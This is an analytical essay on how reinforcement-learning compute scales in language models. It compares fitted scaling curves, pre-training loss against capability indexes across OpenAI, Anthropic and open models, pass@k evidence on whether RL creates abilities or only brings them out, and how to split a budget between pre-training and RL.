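C is RL compute in FLOP and N is the number of weights. The slope k grows with model size but approaches a limit, K_max. A fit to base models with up to 32 billion weights gave a K_max of 0.152 and an N₀ of 17.4 billion, and it closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-weight model learned. The table converts these numbers into the effect of a tenfold increase in RL compute.

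| Model size | Slope k | Fall in failure rate from ten times as much RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |
| Limit for very large models | 0.152 | 30% |

Each tenfold increase in RL compute eliminates about a quarter of a large model's remaining failures but barely improves a small model. Much of this difference appears between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the largest one because it could take more training steps with the same compute.

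The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, but the slope's upper limit was lower. The base model's quality evidently matters as well as its size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also found that lower pre-training loss strongly predicts better performance after a given amount of RL.

If the line for the 72-billion-weight model continued, going from 20% to 80% would take about 80,000 times as much RL compute. This is higher than Ord's figure of 10,000, but the experiments covered a much smaller range. They also limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, so the models could not develop the long reasoning that o1 used.

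Tan and colleagues also studied how many times a developer can reuse problems. With the total number of training examples fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting. Developers can therefore increase RL compute for a while without finding new problems at the same rate. The gains carried over to other mathematics tests but hardly at all to programming or science, and the larger models got worse at a logic puzzle.

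### Predicting beyond the measured range

The ScaleRL curve rises quickly and then levels off, while the Qwen2.5 line keeps rising slowly. Both shapes often fit the same data about equally well. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues also fit their own results well with an S-curve that levels off before failures reach zero.

In the earlier worked example, the pass rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50 between 3,333 and 30,000 GPU-hours. Over that range, a straight line between the two points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, stays within half a percentage point of the S-curve. But if compute rises another ninefold, to 270,000 GPU-hours, the line reaches 0.70 and the S-curve 0.59. A developer with data only up to 30,000 GPU-hours could choose either the line or the S-curve.

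In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues tested this on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The run on mathematics and programming levelled off and fitted the S-curve better, while the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

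Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues mainly tested their predictions on problems like those used in training, where a smooth curve is easier to obtain. Developers have less evidence for predicting performance on new kinds of work.

Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why both shapes fit. They model RL as making a model more likely to use a valid strategy that it can already carry out. Both formulas approximate the result well when this probability changes only moderately, with error bounds below one percentage point for a range of up to 30 points. A good fit over a short run is therefore weak evidence for or against a ceiling.

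### How to spend a larger RL budget

Training curves usually keep the recipe fixed while compute grows. A developer with more compute can change the recipe too. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for the best way to do so, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. They divided the total number of rollouts into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per update × rollouts per problem × updates

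The experiments used between 8 and 2,048 rollouts per problem. Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and levelled off early, while runs with more started slowly and kept improving. The best number of rollouts therefore rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. On problems that the main model initially solved 30–60% of the time, 512 rollouts did best at the largest budgets, and using more gave no further improvement. The limit was lower on problems that the model initially solved at most about 6% of the time.

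The extra rollouts made the model more reliable on easy problems, so it was more likely to solve a problem in all four attempts. On hard problems, they helped it find rare successes, so it was more likely to solve a problem at least once in four attempts.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues suggest that large groups help because problems interfere with one another. An update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another. Even after training on the easier set, the model almost never solved some problems that it had often solved before. Larger groups made progress more even across problems. For a single simple problem, theory would instead favour using the compute for more updates.

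This seems to conflict with ScaleRL, where the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered. But Khatri and colleagues tried only 8 to 32 rollouts, and they kept the batch size fixed by using fewer problems as they added rollouts. Together, the experiments suggest that when a fixed recipe reaches its limit, RL itself can wrongly appear to have stopped working.

A fixed set of problems also limits how much additional rollouts can help. With 6,000 easy problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, 256 rollouts per problem worked best, and 512 led to overfitting.

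In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more rollouts with more varied material for agents by separately increasing the number of environments (the software an agent works in, including its tools and rules), tasks and repeated rollouts. They fitted power laws to the loss, defined as −log(pass rate). For an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and programming, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated rollouts.

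With these exponents, doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the loss above its floor, doubling tasks removes 16%, and doubling repeated rollouts removes 7%. Doubling environments or tasks used almost the same number of tokens, because the model practised on more varied material, while doubling rollouts required more generation. The ranking was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject tested.

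Adding tasks helped very little when there were few environments. In one comparison with equal compute, a better mix of environments, tasks and rollouts raised the success rate by 14 percentage points. For a tenfold increase in compute, He and colleagues recommend about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.35 times as many rollouts per task and a model 1.8 times as large. Their estimates suggest that the early focus on repeated rollouts was wasteful, though they leave out much of the work of finding good environments.

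These findings are compatible with those on group size, because Cheng, Xie and colleagues mostly worked with fixed sets of problems. Within such a set, larger groups can use extra compute up to a point. New environments and tasks can raise performance even when compute stays the same. If developers broaden their training material as budgets grow, the real RL curve may be steeper than one measured on a fixed set. Building that material also costs money, which a plot against training compute leaves out.

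### Why a pass rate must flatten

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so any curve that rises towards it must eventually flatten, even if the model's ability keeps growing steadily. Suppose that each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies a model's odds of success by four on every task. The table shows the model's scores on an easy test and a hard one.

| RL compute | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
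| 1 times | 50% | 1.5% |
| 10 times | 80% | 5.9% |
| 100 times | 94% | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 50% |

The last tenfold increase adds only 4 points on the easy test but 30 on the hard one. RL is neither speeding up nor close to stalling in this example, but someone would infer a speedup from the hard test alone or a near stall from the easy test alone.

The choice of test therefore affects Ord's comparison. His line for o3 ends at 88% on AIME, which leaves little room for gains, so he could learn almost nothing from AIME about the effect of the next tenfold increase in RL compute. Comparing RL with inference on the same test partly avoids this problem, because the upper limit on scores applies to both.

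A curve that flattens at 61% needs a different explanation. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the shortfall, but not all of it, because a larger model in the ScaleRL experiments reached 71% on the same kind of problem. The smaller model had stopped improving while there were still problems it could not solve. This limit depends on the model and training recipe, and larger batches or longer rollouts raised it.

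In 2023, Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman proposed a measure with no upper limit, for smaller RL agents such as those that play games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that it scores an agent by the least training compute that could produce an equally good one. This score can keep rising after the game's own score has nearly levelled off. Tan and colleagues found no equivalent for large language models. Such a measure would also express ability only in units of compute, so a developer could not use it to judge whether the next doubling was worth paying for. To judge that, the developer still needs tests of useful work that are hard enough for current models to fail most of the time.

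## What RL has added to the same base model

Scaling experiments follow one recipe on one model. Released models give a rougher view of RL, but at the largest scale, because some of them seem to share a base model and differ mainly in their later training. Outsiders had to guess which ones until late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Kaplan replied twelve days later with the losses of Anthropic's models. They were debating whether developers should agree on limits to pre-training loss, but readers can also use their figures to compare models that had equally good pre-training and different amounts of RL.

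### Equal loss and unequal scores

OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It reported log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 40% at a loss of 0.904 and about 42% at 0.876.

Kaplan measured ability with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists the losses and internal scores (AECI) that 机器之心 reported from Kaplan's charts, next to Epoch AI's published scores. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the version of 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

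| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130, depending on version |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in AECI. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

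The Claude losses look far lower than OpenAI's only because each company measures loss with its own code, on its own data and in its own units. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) both relay Kaplan's warning about this. Anthropic also tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public ones. Neither problem affects comparisons within one company.

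Anthropic chose these examples to support an argument, so the public scores are a useful check. In those scores, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shrinks to 17 or 18 points and the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 to just under 10, but the order stays the same. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges don't overlap for GPT-4o and o1 or for GPT-4.5 and o3. The evidence from the Sonnet models is a little weaker because the ranges for 3.6 and 3.7 overlap slightly.

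o3 used about ten times o1's training compute, an increase OpenAI attributed to RL, and scored 6.5 points higher on AECI and 4.5 points higher on public ECI. GPT-4.5, a very large pre-training run, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI. OpenAI has not disclosed how much pre-training compute GPT-4.5 used relative to GPT-4o, but if it used ten times as much, a tenfold increase in RL added about two-thirds as many points as a tenfold increase in pre-training. Scores would then rise more slowly with RL compute than with pre-training compute, though not as slowly as Ord's millionfold estimate implies.

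If RL for o1 used 1–5% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 took another 9–45%, while going from GPT-4o to a pre-training run ten times as large took another 900%. On these assumptions, RL gave 13 to 65 times as many points per FLOP. RL compute was still small enough that a tenfold increase took less compute than the original pre-training. For a developer whose RL compute already matches its pre-training compute, pre-training would give more points per FLOP by the same calculation, because both tenfold increases would take the same compute and the pre-training one gave more points.

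### What else differs between these models

Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base, because they can predict code equally well even if one was trained on much more mathematics. OpenAI's test set is also small, so a difference of 0.002 may be noise. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for three consecutive Sonnet models to have a loss of 0.279 if Anthropic had pre-trained each from scratch.

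Inference compute is a bigger complication. o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a setting that allowed 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Since o1's accuracy depended heavily on how long it could reason, much of the 22-point gain would probably disappear if o3 had to answer immediately.

But GPT-4o could not have made the same gain just by generating more tokens, because it had not learned to use them well. The gain came from RL training and longer reasoning together, and the points-per-FLOP figures above leave out the compute for that reasoning. Neither the RL nor the reasoning shows up in the loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki writes in the post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

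The models' post-training also differed in ways other than RL. Better demonstrations, distillation from stronger models and training in tool use would all raise ECI without changing the base model's loss. Neither company has published how much each contributed.

DeepSeek's models allow a similar comparison, and their training budgets are better known. R1 scored 139.3 on public ECI in January 2025, and an update in May scored 141.7 while using almost twice as many tokens per AIME problem. V3.2, released in December, scored 144.6. Training R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training V3, and DeepSeek reported a post-training budget for V3.2 of more than 10% of pre-training. The score therefore rose 5.3 points from R1 to V3.2, with a budget at least twice as large and longer reasoning. DeepSeek also trained the base model on more text between the two releases, which probably accounts for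 some of the gain.

Ivanov tried to separate the contributions statistically. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text published after every model's training data ended. He then fitted

ECI = a + b · (loss of the base model) + c · (release date)

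The coefficient c measures how much a model's score rises per year if the base model gets no better at prediction. Its estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress (between 35% and 75%) came from something other than better prediction by the base model.

That half is probably an upper estimate of what open developers' own RL contributed. The release date is a proxy for everything that improved with time, including longer reasoning and better fine-tuning data. Open developers can also distil from stronger closed models, so part of c may reflect RL that another company did. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 depended on improvements after pre-training much more than this average suggests.

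### Faster falls in loss without faster gains

OpenAI's newer models offer the opposite test of the relationship, because their loss has fallen sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in ECI.

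The 2026 figures can't show how much RL has added since February. Subtracting the effect of lower loss and crediting the rest of the progress to RL would require a stable ratio between loss and ECI, and older models give very different ratios. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91 and public ECI rose by 7 points, which is 0.9 points for each 0.01 of loss. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, AECI rose by 3.6 points for each 0.01. At the lower rate, OpenAI's recent fall in loss would add 14 points a year, which is the whole frontier trend and leaves no progress to credit to RL. At the higher rate, it would add 56 points a year, which plainly did not happen. The uncertainty in GPT-3.5's score alone is large enough to make the calculation unreliable.

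A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. gw presents this as the leading explanation, not as established fact, and it fits the timing well. If it is right, OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 come close to an experiment in which pre-training stayed fixed while post-training continued.

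In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. That progress was substantial, with public ECI rising from 126 for GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2.

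Part of that flat stretch could be a measurement artefact, as Ord suspects of the whole curve's shape. OpenAI switched to a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published losses may not correct for it. With a larger vocabulary, each token holds more text and is harder to predict. If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have had a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement that the chart doesn't show, and more of GPT-5.2's improvement could be due to pre-training. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 wouldn't change, because they use the same vocabulary.

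Ord has also criticised the use of code as the test text. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on it could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov found that the choice of text mattered little for open models. Their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and the 52% estimate barely changed whichever was used. OpenAI could still have changed its mix of training text more abruptly than open developers did. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

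METR has since proposed another explanation for the mismatch, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas ECI also depends on how much the model gains from reasoning at length. Early reasoning models could have raised ECI mainly by using extra tokens better, and the models of 2026 mainly by predicting better, so ECI rose steadily even though loss didn't fall steadily. METR calls this a hypothesis and published it in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

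### When each company sped up

If RL added a lot, progress should have accelerated when companies scaled it up. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later models. For three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

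The timing is less exact than the two lines make it look. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration in ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Several curves without a break also predicted well. Reasoning models brought more RL, more inference compute and visible chains of reasoning at about the same time, so a break in the trend can't separate their effects.

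The fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI says recent RL has not focused on this set-up. The three measures that accelerated lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. One would expect this pattern if RL caused the acceleration and mainly improved performance on tasks fairly similar to those used in training. However, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

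Progress also sped up at different times at different companies. In a late-2026 comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled. People have attributed Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that accelerate AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it could be the same effect of large-scale RL, reaching Anthropic a year later.

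Public ECI scores support the claim about 2024. OpenAI's models gained about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and about 13 points a year from o1-preview to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with no obvious change in pace when OpenAI's gains sped up.

The explanation of Anthropic's later break is more doubtful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 10.5 AECI points over 3.5 Sonnet without any improvement in loss, so Anthropic was benefiting from post-training well before late 2025. Its base models also improved around the time of the break. Loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of AECI scores and found that a jump with the Mythos models plus a slope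 1.63 times as steep fitted about as well as a larger change in slope. Such a jump would suggest a better base model.

Yet Anthropic's scores have continued to rise between models with almost the same loss:

| Models | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 0.250 and 0.248 | 169.9 and 174.6 |
| Internal model from August and Fable 5.2 | 0.238 and 0.237 | 175.8 and 179.4 |

Fable 5.1 came about two months after Fable 5, so the first pair gained at a rate of 28 points a year. METR's trend through Anthropic's recent models rises by 29 points a year, according to dprkay. Improvements after pre-training could therefore account for nearly all of Anthropic's pace over those two months. That is a short interval, though, and the second pair would overstate the gain if Anthropic had not finished training the internal model. Most likely, RL and better base models both contributed to the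 break in Anthropic's trend, while OpenAI's break in 2024 owed much more to RL and the longer reasoning it made possible.

Frontier ECI kept rising in a straight line while RL budgets grew from a few percent of pre-training to about the same size or more, but this also doesn't show whether Ord was right that returns to RL would slow. If the gains from RL had begun to shrink in 2026, the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss could have made up for it, and ECI would have looked the same.

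### Whether RL creates abilities or brings them out

Raschka describes pre-training as supplying knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. If that is all RL does, the base model limits what RL can add, however much compute RL gets.

Researchers have tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

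Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With a small k it measures how reliable the model is, and with a large k it measures whether the model can solve the problems at all. RL can raise the score at small k and lower it at large k. This can happen on a two-problem test if RL makes the model much better at one problem but stops it from trying the approach that occasionally solved the other.

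| | Pass rate on problem A | Pass rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The base models also gave high probabilities to the reasoning that the RL models wrote, so they could already produce it. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL, as developers then practised it, made models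 more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, but reading can cover only a small sample. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the RL models stayed ahead of the base models at large k on several mathematics tests. A language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate its judgments were.

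The length of the RL run may matter too. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They kept the model from settling on a few strategies too early by penalising drift from a reference copy and periodically replacing that copy with the current model. The trained model often succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Gains in pass@k were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

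*ProRL* shows that a short run on familiar mathematics can understate what RL can teach. It is weaker evidence about base models, because its starting model had already learned to reason through distillation from R1. RL may have brought out some abilities the model had already learned from R1, even where it appeared to create them.

Work from 2026 suggests that the result is more likely a consequence of how developers run RL than a fixed limit. If models lose variety because they learn easy tasks first, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* argues, developers can counter this with harder tasks and larger groups of rollouts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got gains from large groups on hard problems, but they measured those gains over only four attempts per problem, which is too few to show a new ability. The experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggests that a single RL run can narrow a model's range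 of methods and occasionally add to it.

The distinction matters less to a developer than it may seem. If RL raises a pass rate from 1% to 50%, a user needs an average of two attempts per success instead of 100. R1-Zero's training run used 5.3 million rollouts at about 10N FLOP per token, while a finished model uses 2N per token to attempt a problem. If the attempts were as long as the rollouts, saving 98 attempts per solved problem would save as much compute as the run used after about 270,000 problems. A user of the base model would also need a way to recognise the one right answer among 100, which is often harder to find than the compute.

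On long tasks, the distinction between bringing out an ability and adding one nearly disappears. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't repair its mistakes would complete a 500-step task about once in 10²³ attempts. If RL raised its reliability to 99.9% per step, it would succeed 61% of the time. The base model could already do each step, so by a strict definition RL would only have brought out an ability. But nobody could have sampled a complete success from the base model. Studies of pass@k on mathematics problems miss this kind of gain, which is the kind agent developers want most.

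### Further RL on Kimi K3

Cognition made SWE-2 by running its own RL on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already trained extensively with RL on agentic coding. Cognition reports that its RL "still finds substantial headroom". The table compares SWE-2's results with those of GPT-6 Astra and SWE-1.7, Cognition's previous model, which had about a third as many weights.

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
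|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

Cognition's RL added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on each test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where K3 had little room to improve, it removed 38% of the remaining failures. Any one of these differences could be partly due to chance, and FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, but scores rose on all four tests. The company also reports that SWE-2 scores higher than K3 across the full range of running costs. This is better evidence for RL than the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, because longer and more expensive answers can't explain a gain at equal cost.

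Replacing the starting model raised scores more than the additional RL did on three of the four tests. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 31 points higher than SWE-1.7 before Cognition's RL, which added another 4.5. The exception was FrontierCode, where the new starting model added 2 points and the RL added 6. Some of K3's lead came from Moonshot's RL, so these figures don't cleanly separate the effects of pre-training and RL. They do show that a developer would have struggled to reach the same scores by continuing to train an older, smaller model.

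Cognition has said that it tripled its number of RL environments, but not how much compute it used to get these gains. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 5-point gain required a small run or one comparable to Moonshot's own.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover are much more optimistic about how much RL can still add. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), they consider it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. They present this as a judgement and say it is unclear how much post-training depends on better base models. Results on Terminal-Bench 4 give some reason for caution, at least for open models. SWE-2 closed only about a sixth of the gap between K3 and GPT-6 Astra, though Astra's lead may come partly from RL.

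## How to divide a budget between pre-training and RL

A developer with one more unit of compute should spend it on whichever stage improves the model more. Each stage gives diminishing returns, so shifting compute towards the stage with the larger gain gradually closes the gap between them. The split is best when the last unit of compute produces the same gain in either stage. RL can therefore be the better use of the next unit even if pre-training supplied nearly everything the model knows.

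### A worked example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that performance depends on the two stages like this:

performance = a · log P + b · log R

P is pre-training compute, R is RL compute, and together they make up the budget. One more unit of pre-training adds a gain proportional to a/P, and one more unit of RL adds a gain proportional to b/R. The two gains are equal when R/P = b/a, which gives

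best RL share = R / (P + R) = b / (a + b)

If a is 3 and b is 1, the best RL share is 25%. These values match Ord's estimate that a millionfold increase in RL is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Even under that pessimistic estimate, the best share is much larger than the roughly 3.6% of GPU-hours that R1-Zero's RL received. If a tenfold increase in RL added two-thirds as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, as the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 tentatively suggested, the best share would be 40%.

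A moderate error in the split does little harm. The table shows how much more total compute a developer using a different split would need to match the performance of the best one when a is 3 and b is 1.

| RL share | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | None |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 73% |
| 90% | 229% |

One developer could spend 10% of its budget on RL and another 50%, and both could be close to the optimum, so a developer can choose a good split with only rough estimates of a and b.

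Now suppose RL is inefficient by a constant factor k, so that it takes k times as much compute to have the same effect. The RL term becomes

b · log(R/k) = b · log R − b · log k

The penalty lowers performance by the same amount at every split. The next unit of RL still adds b/R, so the best share for RL stays at 25% even if k is 10,000. Ord's count of bits per FLOP therefore can't determine the split by itself. A penalty that grows with the size of the run does change the best share. For example, if rollouts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, b halves and the best share falls to 14%.

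For the same reason, the formula gives a share of whatever resource limits the developer. If that resource is GPU time, RL should get 25% of the GPU-hours. If RL uses two to seven times as much GPU time per FLOP as pre-training, that share is only about 5–14% of the total FLOP.

The formula has no ceiling, but gains from RL with a fixed recipe eventually level off. Near that point b falls towards zero, and additional compute should go to pre-training or to changes that raise the ceiling, such as larger batches. The formula also treats the two stages as independent, but in the Qwen2.5 experiments larger models gained more from the same increase in RL. When a better base model learns faster from RL, pre-training both improves the model directly and makes RL more effective. Only an experiment that varies both stages can measure the second effect.

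### Varying both stages in chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports an experiment of this kind. It uses chess because models with only a few million weights can play it to some extent, which makes it practical to repeat the whole training process many times.

The researchers wrote each chess move as four tokens and trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the moves in human games. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. During RL, the models attempted chess puzzles and received a reward only if they found every move of the solution. The researchers started RL from different points in pre-training, which gave them 36 combinations of pre-training and RL compute.

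They fitted the pass rate with a joint law:

pass rate = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ R − 20)

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pre-training tokens and R the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Lower loss predicted a higher pass rate after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest RL budget. The gain g rose with the number of pre-training tokens and, more weakly, with model size.

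The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget. For the model with 20 million weights, it rose from 5% to 32%. The share starts small because a weak base model learns little from RL, so early compute should go to pre-training. It grows because pre-training later reduces the loss more slowly, while each unit of RL compute teaches the model more.

To estimate the best split at untested budgets, the researchers combined their law with the Chinchilla law, which predicts loss from model size and the amount of text. They compared 400 splits at each of 260 budgets. The best RL share was about 20% at the smallest budget where a model of 50 million weights was the best choice, and 28% at the smallest budget where a model of 680 million weights was. The amount of pre-training text stayed close to the best amount under the Chinchilla law without any RL. At least in this setting, a developer could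 first divide compute between pre-training and RL, then divide the pre-training share between model size and text in the usual way.

These shares apply to a single attempt at each puzzle. RL hardly raised the chance that the larger models would solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it, whereas more pre-training often raised it. On hard puzzles, RL raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model was already likely to make. A developer who wants the widest range of solvable problems should therefore give RL a smaller share than one who wants reliable first attempts.

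The trend may not hold for frontier models. The best RL share rose by 8 points while model size grew 13.6-fold, or about 7 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate held, a model with 400 billion active weights would need an RL share of just under half, which is close to what xAI reported for Grok 4. That agreement is weak evidence that the trend holds, because the largest budget in the chess calculation was 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶, and the actual runs were smaller still. The joint law is also a local approximation for runs far from their ceiling, so it can't show where RL would stop helping.

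Chess training also differs from a general-purpose model's training in two ways that have opposite effects on the best split. All of the pre-training text was chess, so it was far more relevant to the RL tasks than most web text is to programming. With less relevant text, the best share for RL might be larger. But a chess puzzle takes only a few moves, while an agent's rollout can take hours, and the extra noise and waiting time would make RL less productive.

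A test on ordinary text supports the law but not the percentages. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics, and ran RL from 14 points in that training. Lower loss again predicted better results after RL, and more text again made RL faster. Because the test used only one model size, it gives little evidence of how the best split changes with scale.

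### A model in which RL's share falls again

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, found that the best share of the budget for RL first rises as the total budget grows and then falls. They studied equations for a very simple learner, not language models, and checked the equations against simulations.

In this model, some directions in the data carry useful information and others are mostly noise. Pre-training estimates the useful directions from a limited sample and then freezes the result. A simple classifier uses the estimated directions to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects each wrong decision, but some corrections are mistaken. RL changes the classifier only when every decision in the series is right.

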